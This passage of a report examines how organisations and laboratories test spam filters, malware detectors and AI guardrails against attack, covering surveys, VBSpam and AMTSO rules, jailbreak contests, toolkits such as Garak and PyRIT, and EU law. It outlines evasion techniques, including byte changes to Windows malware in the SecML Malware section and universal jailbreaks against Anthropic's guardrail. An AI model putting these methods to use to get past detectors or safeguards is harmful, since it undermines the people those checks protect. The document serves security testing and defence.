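An organisation has less reason to test a model if attackers can't send it anything. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could see or change in one of their AI projects (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). In about a third of the projects, outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In a quarter, they had no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% reported enough access for a black-box one.

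The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could make and compared the answers with an earlier review of black-box evasion attacks.

| Queries allowed | Participants, % | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6 | – |
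| No answer | 19.1 | – |

Among the participants surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, 24.1% allowed at least 1,000 queries (the sum of the last three groups that gave an answer). That is more than half of the 44.4% whose systems accepted any queries at all, so ten of the eleven attacks would fit within the limits of most systems that outsiders can query. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because few systems set their limit at the number of queries most published attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more.

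A limit of 100 queries may not be much protection. When Nasr and colleagues' search attack got past the PIGuard guardrail, it usually needed fewer than 100 queries. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the system, as with Gmail's file router, may not need to query the real one.

The participants could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about. Of those who said outsiders couldn't access their training data, about 42% also said that some of it came from public sources, where an attacker could poison it before the company collected it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher than their figures.

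### Tests before release

The most direct evidence about testing comes from a small interview study, *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). Its 21 participants were data scientists and engineers who had built predictive models for companies or gathered data for them. Almost none had tested a model against attack before releasing it, or had even considered doing so. None reported monitoring a working model for attacks. They knew how to evaluate and monitor ordinary software, but hadn't applied this to attacks on their models.

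This is limited evidence that organisations neglect to test security mechanisms, because none of the 20 participants who disclosed their field listed a spam filter, a malware detector or anything similar. The participants worked on systems that forecast sales, valued houses, transcribed telephone calls and recommended products. A team that builds an antivirus product expects hostile files and may well test for them, though the Cylance bypass suggests that such tests can miss simple attacks.

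Mink and colleagues recruited their participants through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. Freelancers may know less than permanent staff about what a company's security department does after they hand over a model. The 21 interviews are enough to identify what gets in the way of defences, which was the researchers' aim; they were not trying to measure how common each obstacle is.

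### The rise from 37% to 64%

Newer figures are more encouraging. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in the 2026 survey. In 2026, 40% said they reviewed their tools periodically and 24% said they assessed them once. About a third had no process for assessing them before deployment.

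Chance can't explain a rise this large. For its 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum used answers from 804 people, whom it surveyed between August and October 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) used 321 answers from a year earlier. If both had been random samples, the margin of error for the difference between them would be:

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 321 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 804) ≈ 6 percentage points

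Some of the 27-point rise could have come from the Forum reaching different kinds of organisation. Neither sample was random, and the second was two and a half times as large as the first. The later respondents included academics and people from civil society as well as company executives and public officials. It seems unlikely that this explains the whole rise, since companies had also bought many more AI tools by then and had more reason to set up a process.

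It is harder to know what the 64% were doing, because the World Economic Forum asked whether the organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. A company could truthfully say yes if it sends each supplier a questionnaire, checks where the supplier stores data, or hires a team to attack the product for a month. Leaked data was the most common worry about generative AI in the same survey, named by 34% of respondents. Many of the assessments may therefore check whether employees can safely paste documents into a chatbot.

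The question also covers every kind of AI tool, and respondents may not have counted their older detectors. A company that has used a machine-learning spam filter for fifteen years may think of it as part of the email system. The figure could therefore overstate or understate how many organisations test their detectors. The company might assess its new chatbot but never test the filter, or it might have no process for AI tools but include the filter in its regular penetration tests.

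The survey sets a rough upper limit on how many of these organisations attack their AI tools before deploying them. An organisation that does this has a process for assessing the tools' security, so no more than about 64% could have been doing it for AI tools generally, and the true share could be far lower.

Another figure is closer to the subject of learned detectors. In the 2026 survey, 77% of organisations said they had adopted AI for cybersecurity, most often to detect phishing (52%) or respond to intrusions and anomalies (46%). If 77% use AI in their defences and 36% have no process for assessing AI tools, the two groups must overlap, assuming that both percentages refer to the same respondents:

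77% + 36% − 100% = 13%

At least 13% of the organisations, and possibly as many as 36%, therefore used AI for security without any process for assessing AI tools before deployment. Some may have bought products that the supplier had tested well, but they were relying on the supplier to have done so.

### Why organisations skip testing

The surveys only partly support cost as the explanation. In 2020 only six of Kumar and colleagues' 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. Mink and colleagues' participants also described company pressure to pursue other goals and a lack of resources for defences. Yet if money were the main obstacle, large companies should have had more safeguards, and Grosse and colleagues found in 2022 that an organisation's size didn't significantly predict how many it had.

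Practitioners may worry more about losing accuracy. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals what aspect of a machine-learning project would be most affected by security measures. The paper reports that 68% chose accuracy, presumably eight people, and that the rest chose time or overall performance. Participants also rated money as less important than ethics or convenience, although they may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they put money before ethics.

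Twelve people are too few to represent an industry, and Kakkad and colleagues call this part of their evidence exploratory. They recruited some of the participants at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the paper. Concern about accuracy is a reason to avoid some defences, but it isn't a reason to avoid testing, because attacking a copy of a spam filter doesn't change how the working filter sorts mail. A manager who doesn't expect a repair to be worthwhile may see no point in looking for the fault, but the test could reveal a problem that is easy to fix, like the badly chosen features in Cylance's antivirus program.

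The evidence that organisations lack the skills is stronger. Only five of the 28 organisations in 2020 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. In the 2022 survey, 82% of participants said they knew about machine learning, but only 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on models. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reported similar results from an earlier online survey of practitioners. Later papers also report that this survey found low awareness of security, but they differ on its size. Grosse and colleagues give 83 participants, and Kakkad and colleagues give 72.

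Mink and colleagues explain how the gap persists. Their participants learned what their projects, courses and compliance rules required, which rarely included attacks on models. Those who became curious about these attacks mostly had to read research papers. Security training doesn't necessarily help either. Kakkad and colleagues asked 15 students what they had learned from capture-the-flag contests, in which people practise breaking into computer systems. Nine had learned about attacking websites and only one about attacking machine learning.

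In Kakkad and colleagues' survey of professionals, people with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Mink and colleagues' finding that several participants regarded machine learning and security as completely separate fields. A data scientist who holds this view will consider a spam filter finished once it performs well on held-out data.

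Even skilled staff may not know whose job it is to do the testing. Mink and colleagues found that companies hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for defending models, and that the machine-learning and security teams hardly talked to each other. Responsibility can also be unclear when several companies are involved. Nearly half of the participants in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. Suppose a bank buys a phishing detector from a supplier who built it on a free language model. The model's developer didn't know that anyone would use it to detect phishing, the supplier doesn't know the bank's settings, and the bank assumes that the supplier tested the product. The detector can go untested even though all three behaved reasonably.

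Many practitioners don't expect an attack. In the 2022 survey, half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Those who considered evasion irrelevant most often said an attacker couldn't reach the data the model would receive. Others said the attack didn't apply to their use, or that nobody would have a motive. For a model that forecasts a company's sales from its own accounts, these are good reasons not to spend money on a test, and they are consistent with Raff and colleagues' advice that most companies don't need robust models.

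These reasons are weak for a learned detector. Anyone can send email to a spam filter, and the spammers it is meant to stop have the strongest motive to evade it. Participants who worked in IT security rated evasion as significantly more relevant than other participants did. But in 2020 a security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that attacks on models looked "futuristic", and that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware. Phishing emails and malicious files often have to get past a learned detector before they do any harm. If one succeeds by evading the detector, the company will probably record it as phishing or malware rather than as an attack on a model, so the analyst will have no reason to change his view.

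In the 2022 survey, organisations had more safeguards if the participant had experienced a circumvention or expected one. Some may have added safeguards after a circumvention. Others may have noticed it only because they already had safeguards such as incident response. Because the survey asked each participant only once, its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

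## Product tests, red-teaming, standards and laws

A buyer who can't attack a detector before relying on it can at least look for one that an independent laboratory has tested. For spam filters, the best-documented scheme is VBSpam, run by the British company Virus Bulletin. *VBSpam methodology* gives the test procedure and the award criteria.

### How a spam filter earns an award

Virus Bulletin collects spam from outside suppliers and from its own spam traps, which are email addresses that exist only to attract unwanted mail. It forwards this spam, along with legitimate mail from discussion lists and newsletters, to every product almost immediately and records whether the product marks each message as spam. Testing continues all year, but only results from four official periods count towards the public awards.

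Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, reported on a 16-day period in May 2026. They sent the products 99,011 emails, of which 97,781 were spam, 1,177 were ordinary legitimate messages and 53 were newsletters. Each product received a score:

final score = spam catch rate − 5 × false positive rate

A newsletter counts for a fifth as much as any other legitimate email, so the 53 newsletters and 1,177 other legitimate emails in May counted as about 1,188 emails (1,177 + 53 ÷ 5). Blocking one legitimate email that wasn't a newsletter therefore lowered a product's score by 5 ÷ 1,188, or 0.42 percentage points, as much as missing about 410 spam messages.

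To earn the VBSpam award, a product must score at least 98 and deliver legitimate mail reasonably quickly, so that a filter can't gain an advantage by holding messages back. For the higher award, VBSpam+, the filter must catch 99.5% of spam, block no ordinary legitimate mail and block no more than 2.5% of newsletters.

False positives can decide whether a product passes a test. In the last quarter of 2025, Coro Email Security caught 99.758% of spam but blocked four legitimate emails, and its score of 97.884 fell just short of an award, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025). It would have passed if it had blocked only three. In May 2026 it blocked no legitimate emails and earned the higher award.

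Nine of the ten full commercial products in the May test won an award, and eight of those won the higher award. The best missed 12 spam messages and the weakest of the nine missed about 600. The free, open-source version of Rspamd missed 32% of the spam and blocked 39 of the 1,177 legitimate emails, so the test can distinguish a poor filter from a good one.

The nine awards may give too favourable a picture of the market, because half of the products that Virus Bulletin tested don't appear in the report. Their makers chose private tests, whose results aren't published. A company can't withdraw from the public test once an official period has begun, but if it expects a bad result, it can choose a private test beforehand.

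A filter that blocks none of 1,177 legitimate emails in a test could still have a true false positive rate as high as 0.25%, by the same calculation as for a run of failed attacks. The legitimate emails also come mainly from discussion lists and are mostly in English, so the result may not hold for a German company's invoices. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) warned that a filter with a 98% catch rate in the test wouldn't necessarily catch 98% of a customer's spam.

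### Who adapts in the spam test

Virus Bulletin uses only real emails and doesn't write its own to imitate targeted attacks. As with figures from live mail services, the senders had therefore had a chance to adapt to current filters. One phishing email in the May test was a notification from Jira, a widely used service for tracking work requests, containing a false warning about a Danish web domain. It came from Jira's own servers with a valid signature, so a filter that trusted the sender would have let it through. Another email had a harmful link inside a Word document and probably came from a hijacked business account.

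These are evasions, and most of the products handled such mail well. But the test includes no adaptive attacks on a particular product. An attacker targeting one company might well use such an attack, and the message would be unlikely to reach a spam trap.

Only the vendors get to adapt. Outside the official test periods, Virus Bulletin sends them weekly feedback that includes up to 400 emails in each category that their product misjudged. They can use these to improve the product, which helps customers who receive similar mail. But the official test draws on the same kinds of sources, so a product that has had months of this feedback may do better in the test than on other mail.

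Virus Bulletin's test covers the whole filter, including checks on the sender and on attachments, which most of the laboratory attacks on spam filters left out. It differs slightly from normal use because Virus Bulletin replaces the spam trap's address wherever it appears in a message, which can invalidate the digital signature that links the message to its sender. Virus Bulletin passes on the sender's original internet address so that products can still check it.

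A company that reads these results before choosing a filter could reasonably say it has a process for assessing AI tools, which would put it among the 64% in the World Economic Forum's survey. It would have good evidence about bulk spam but hardly any about an attacker who targets the filter.

### Antivirus and phishing tests

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tests antivirus products for protection, speed and usability, which includes false alarms. It has traditionally given up to six points in each category and certified products that score at least 10 of the 18 points, with at least one in each category. Under those rules, a fast product with no false alarms could earn a certificate with a single point for protection. Most products score far higher for protection, but buyers should check that score as well as the certificate. To measure protection, AV-TEST exposes every product to recent malware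 it has collected, but it doesn't alter detected files and test them again.

The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tests protection against phishing every quarter. Its *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* describes a test with at least 100 phishing pages, with addresses taken from spam and a program that searches the web. The laboratory also tests at least 100 legitimate online banking sites to count false alarms. It updates each product, keeps the default settings and allows full access to the vendor's online services, so the test covers the whole product as an ordinary customer would use it.

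Because the sample is only 100 pages, a product that blocks 90 of them could have a true blocking rate anywhere from about 82% to 95%, even if the pages were chosen at random from all the phishing pages in use. So a buyer can't tell from one such test whether a product that blocks 94 pages is really better than one that blocks 90. Results over several quarters would be more reliable.

AV-Comparatives also runs an Advanced Threat Protection test, for which its staff build a small set of intrusions using the tools and methods of skilled attackers. This is closer to a security test, because the attacks are new to every product. But the testers use the same set on every product, so the attacks are still static.

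Who paid for a test also matters. AV-Comparatives' *Single Product Tests and Reviews* lists reviews that vendors such as Trend Micro and McAfee commissioned for their own products. A commissioned test can be honest, but a vendor is likely to order one for a feature it expects to do well. A review of one product also doesn't show the buyer how it compares with others.

### Rules for the testers

Virus Bulletin ran its May test under the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security companies and testing laboratories. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a laboratory to send vendors its test plan between two months and five business days before the test starts. The plan must describe the method, the scoring and the source of the samples.

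Several rules are meant to stop vendors from cheating. Vendors may not change a product during a test to influence the result. A vendor that formally takes part must disclose any feature that recognises a test, for instance from the tester's folder names. It must also disclose any important difference between the tested version and the one customers receive. AMTSO calls a version specially prepared for a test a "golden sample". Testers can still include products from vendors that don't formally take part, but those vendors don't have to make these disclosures.

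AMTSO says in its own notice that the standard covers transparency and fairness and doesn't assure accurate results. A laboratory can comply by testing a product on a thousand old files, provided that it announces the plan and treats everyone alike. Buyers can learn from AMTSO's confirmation that a test was fair, but they have to read the test plan to find out how hard it was.

A laboratory could use adaptive attacks and still treat products equally, even though the attacks would differ from one product to the next. It could give each product the same attacker, with the same tools, working time and number of queries, and report how many goals the attacker reached. Nasr and colleagues compared language-model defences in much this way. Testing products like this would be more expensive than running the same files through every product, and vendors would probably have more to dispute.

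### Tests for products that protect AI agents

The newest testing rules cover products that protect AI agents, including many guardrails. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) appeared as a draft in June, and its *Documents* page lists the adopted version under 2 September. The contributors came from testing laboratories and from vendors such as F-Secure and Avira.

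The draft deals sensibly with several problems that weakened the research tests described earlier. One is how to separate the product's work from the language model's. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 attacks on an agent protected by a guardrail, and 10 succeed. It could report that the guardrail stopped 90%. But if the same attacks succeed only 40 times when the guardrail is switched off, the model was already resisting the other 60. If the 10 successes are among those 40, the guardrail's real contribution is:

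(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

Under the draft, testers should first run each attack without the product and normally keep only those that succeed. If the model refuses a request by itself, testers should record the refusal separately and not credit it to the product. A guardrail would therefore get no credit for blocking the static attacks that failed against undefended GPT-5 Mini in Nasr and colleagues' study.

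Testers should also distinguish between detecting an attack and preventing it. A product that raises an alarm after the agent has emailed a password to a stranger has detected the attack but not prevented it. A product that misses the malicious instruction but blocks the email can still receive full credit. Judging products by outcome lets testers compare a guardrail that reads text with a system like Progent that checks actions.

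Language models don't always respond in the same way, so the draft recommends repeating a test and reporting the range of results where this makes a material difference. It also recommends separate tests on harmless work that looks suspicious, such as a developer's request to search a project for passwords left in the code by mistake.

The draft doesn't require the tester to revise an attack after the product blocks it. It includes attacks spread over several messages, but a tester can write the whole sequence in advance. It suggests that a skilled laboratory may try more advanced attacks when a vendor claims its product stops them, and lets each laboratory decide how many attempts to make. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same guidelines and give very different estimates of a product's security. The draft also excludes poisoning and sets no pass mark.

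Laboratories have already begun selling such tests. AMTSO's register entry *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a test that SecureIQLab announced in March and began in April, with a publication date of 20 July. NSS Labs has announced an eight-part method that covers, among other things, resistance to prompt injection, prevention of data leaks and the security of the tools an agent uses. The company describes the method as adversarial, but the announcement is marketing material, and a buyer would need the detailed protocol to know whether the attacks change in response to the product. SecurityBrief UK reported that NSS Labs also recommends independent, adversarial testing to companies, which is good advice, although NSS Labs has a commercial interest in their following it.

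### Red teams and predefined attacks

Red-teaming, in which people or automated agents deliberately attack a system, is closer to a real security test than most product tests are. OWASP, a non-profit known for its work on website security, distinguishes such testing from performance validation in its guidance *AI security testing*. Performance validation resembles a held-out test, and a supplier can do it thoroughly without ever attacking the model.

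Companies increasingly want to automate these attacks. Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, told Help Net Security in March 2026 that adversarial tests should run automatically whenever a company changes a model, a prompt or an agent's configuration. This would solve the problem of the filter that changes every night but is tested only once a year. However, Wang was describing predefined sets of attacks. These are good at detecting when a change has reopened an old weakness, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues updated the MTK guardrail, but a company still needs someone to look for new weaknesses.

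Buyers can learn very little about the strength of a test from the phrase "we red-teamed it". It could mean an afternoon of pasting old jailbreaks into a chat window or two months of work by hired specialists. Buyers should ask how many people took part, what they knew about the system, how long they had and whether they could see the result of each attempt. Buyers should also ask what the supplier repaired afterwards and whether the same people attacked the repaired version.

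### Competitions and bounties

Prizes attract outsiders who have no reason to go easy on the product. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition ran each year from 2019 to 2022, starting with malware. In the first year, contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and full details of three learned detectors. They earned a point each time a program they had altered got past one of the detectors, and the winner scored the maximum of 150. The organisers ran the altered programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, to check that they still did what the originals had done.

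That result shows that three detectors were weak against an attacker who knew everything about them. In later years, contestants could also enter their own detectors, which others then attacked as black boxes. To qualify, a detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware and wrongly block less than 1% of harmless files, so nobody could win by blocking everything. If attackers had equal scores, the one who had used fewer queries ranked higher. The 2021 competition added the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues later analysed.

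This design measures evasion much better than a fixed collection of files does. The attacks adapt to the detector, the sandbox rules out changes that break the malware, and the query count gives some idea of the attacker's effort. But most of the detectors were models built by contestants or supplied by the organisers, without the other layers of a commercial antivirus product. A buyer could learn from the contest which kinds of detector tend to fail, but not whether to buy a particular product.

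Anthropic has run similar contests. In 2024 it invited people to attack a prototype guardrail that checked both the questions put to a Claude model and the model's answers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions on a list. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

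Anthropic loosened the guardrail and opened the new version to the public for a week in February 2025. This time, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the contest, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants and questions differed between the two contests, so the results don't measure the exact effect of the loosening. But anyone who relied on the first contest would have overestimated the later version, which is why a test has to use the version that customers will get.

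These contests have adaptive attackers by design, since each participant can read the answer and try again. They test the guardrail and the language model together, and a success means the attacker got something he wanted. Gray Swan, whose figures for Claude models appeared earlier, also holds public contests on AI agents. The main weakness is that the organiser chooses the goals and the prize. A prize of $15,000 may not tempt someone who could sell the method to criminals for more, so the lack of a winner is weaker evidence of security than a win is of vulnerability.

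A bug bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they report at any time, so it can continue after a contest has ended. Its value for a learned detector depends on which weaknesses the rules cover. A company may pay for a flaw that lets an intruder read other people's mail but treat a single spam message that gets past the filter as an ordinary mistake. A buyer whose supplier has a bounty should check whether it covers evading the model.

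### Toolkits

An organisation with some technical staff can also run its own attacks on a detector, using free software. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) complained that machine learning lacked systematic procedures for evaluating security in different uses. They presented SecML Malware, a toolkit that partly fills this gap for Windows malware detectors.

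Projected gradient descent can change any number in a picture, but one wrong byte may stop a program from running. Demetrio and colleagues therefore start with a list of safe changes and search only among those. In their notation, the attacker tries to:

maximise L(h(x; δ), y; θ), provided that g(δ) ≤ ε

Here x is the malicious file, y is its correct label and θ stands for the detector's parameters. The numbers in δ describe which changes to make, and h applies them without changing what the program does. L is again the loss. The function g measures the size of the changes, here as the number of bytes the attacker alters or adds, and ε is the limit on that size.

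Attackers can change many parts of a Windows program without breaking it. Each program still begins with a header for DOS, the operating system that Windows replaced. Windows needs only its opening letters, "MZ", and a four-byte number that gives the position of the real header, so attackers can overwrite the rest. They can also enlarge the gaps between parts of the file and fill them with anything, or add material at the end, as Skylight did to get past Cylance's product.

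If the tester can see inside the detector, the toolkit uses gradients to choose the bytes. Otherwise, it can use a genetic algorithm, which inserts pieces of harmless programs into the file, keeps the combinations that lower the detector's score and mixes them to make new ones. Because the safe changes are designed to keep the program working, the tester doesn't have to run it in a sandbox after every step. Demetrio and colleagues found that these attacks seriously weakened well-known research detectors and that some also worked on commercial products they hadn't been designed for.

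Similar toolkits exist for other detectors:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, automates evasion and poisoning attacks on many types of model.
- TextAttack changes words and letters in a text until a classifier gives a different answer, which makes it suitable for spam filters.
- Garak, from the chip company Nvidia, sends a language model a large library of known kinds of attack and checks the replies.
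- PyRIT, from Microsoft, can have one language model attack another over several messages and use a third to judge the results.

These programs save a tester from writing each attack from scratch, as AutoAttack does for the image models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The tester still has to decide which attacker to imitate and check that the attack is working properly. A company that runs Garak with its default settings has carried out a broad static test, while one that uses PyRIT to attack its own guardrail has started an adaptive one. The quality of the adaptive test depends heavily on which model does the attacking, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini 4 Argon.

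### Standards and guidance

NIST publishes the most widely used list of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on classifiers, as well as prompt injection and other attacks on models that generate text or images. It also describes the known defences and their limits. Like Barreno and colleagues' scheme, it gives testers a good list of attacks to consider. It is voluntary and doesn't specify how many attacks a detector must withstand.

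In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev counted more than 11,354 papers on such attacks published between 2021 and July 2024. He attributed the growth in such papers to the lack of mathematical guarantees of security for AI algorithms. Testers are unlikely to run out of published attacks, but it is hard to choose a manageable number that suit the detector and to repeat them often enough.

The European standards body ETSI goes further by requiring tests in its baseline security requirements for AI, which first appeared as a technical specification in 2025 and became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in 2026. Developers must assess the security of models and systems before releasing them, and the organisations that operate them must also test them before deployment, with the developers' help. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It also requires developers to treat a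 major update as a new model and test it again.

Those provisions would fill several of the gaps that practitioners described in interviews. The bank in the earlier example couldn't assume that its supplier had tested the phishing detector, because the standard gives both of them a duty. But ETSI sets no minimum attack success rate, number of attempts or attacker skill level, so an organisation could comply with a weak test. Nobody has to follow the standard unless a contract or a law refers to it. A company that retrains its filter every night would also have to decide which updates count as major.

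ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes methods for testers, including adversarial attacks and techniques from ordinary software testing such as differential and metamorphic testing. In differential testing, the tester gives several programs the same input and looks for disagreements. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that it doesn't. Metamorphic testing is easy to apply to a spam filter, since adding a polite closing line to an advertisement shouldn't make the filter accept it. The document is a technical report, so it sets no pass mark.

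ISO/IEC 27090, from the two main international standards bodies, was a draft international standard in 2025. It gives guidance on recognising and reducing security threats to AI systems throughout their life. Guidance standards contain recommendations instead of requirements, so a supplier can claim to follow it without having passed a test. A buyer could still use it to check whether the supplier has considered each threat it describes.

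### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for AI to withstand attacks. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, although an authority can question whether those were suitable.

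These duties don't apply yet. The EU planned to apply them from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The European Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready.

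Article 15 won't apply to most learned security mechanisms even then. The European Commission's web page about the Act gives spam filters as an example of AI with minimal or no risk, for which the Act introduces no rules. The Act does treat the safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, as high-risk. But under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" shouldn't qualify as safety components, so a power company's intrusion detector probably wouldn't count as one. Recitals guide the interpretation of the Act and aren't binding, though a court would probably follow one as clear as this.

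This makes sense if the Act is meant to regulate harm that AI does directly. A recruitment system's mistake may deprive somebody of a job, which is more serious than a spam filter losing a message. The approach is less satisfactory for an organisation whose other defences depend on the filter, because the harm from a missed phishing email comes from the criminal who sent it, and the Act's categories mostly leave out that kind of harm.

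A guardrail can still come under Article 15 indirectly. If a company builds a recruitment system on a language model and uses a guardrail to block instructions that applicants hide in their CVs, the guardrail is one of the measures protecting a high-risk system, so the company would need evidence that it works. A shop that used the same guardrail for its chatbot would have no such duty.

The Act's most explicit requirement for adversarial testing is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the largest models, must carry out and document adversarial tests to find and reduce those risks. The tests may well cover these models' guardrails, but the article places no duty on the makers of separate spam filters, malware detectors and small guardrail models.

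The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, another EU law, may matter more for antivirus products. It covers software and devices sold in the EU, and its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to test the security of their products regularly. The law classes antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detectors as important products, which face stricter rules on proving compliance. It was written with ordinary software flaws in mind, so it is not yet clear whether authorities will treat a model's susceptibility to good-word attacks as a vulnerability that the manufacturer should have found.

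Recent American state laws on AI safety, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so selling or using a spam filter doesn't by itself bring a company under them.

### The schemes compared

The table applies the four questions from the first section to each scheme.

| Scheme | Which attacker? | Does the attacker adapt to the product? | Whole system or model only? | Does anyone repeat the test? |
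|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus Bulletin's spam test | Real senders, mainly of bulk mail | No | Whole filter, with some changes to the emails | Yes, all year, with four public reports |
| AV-TEST's antivirus test | Authors of malware already in circulation | No | Whole product | Yes, several times a year |
| AV-Comparatives' phishing test | Authors of phishing pages already in circulation | No | Whole product with default settings | Yes, every quarter |
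| AMTSO's testing standard | The laboratory decides | Not required | The laboratory decides | The laboratory decides |
| AMTSO's draft guidelines for AI agents | Depends on what the vendor claims to stop | Not required | Whole chain of actions where possible | Repeated runs within a test; no schedule for later versions |
| Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition | White-box in 2019, black-box later | Yes | Mostly the model, with a check that malware still runs | Yearly from 2019 to 2022, with different detectors |
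| Anthropic's guardrail contests | Outsiders who see only the answers | Yes | Guardrail and language model together | Two contests on different versions |
| SecML Malware toolkit | White-box or black-box, as the user chooses | Yes | Usually the model | Whenever the user runs it |
| NIST's AI 100-2 and ISO/IEC 27090 | Many kinds described | No test prescribed | No test prescribed | No test prescribed |
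| ETSI's EN 304 223 | The tester decides | Not required | Models and systems | Required before release and after major updates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Outsiders who try to manipulate a high-risk system | Not specified | Whole system | Security required throughout the system's life; no test interval |
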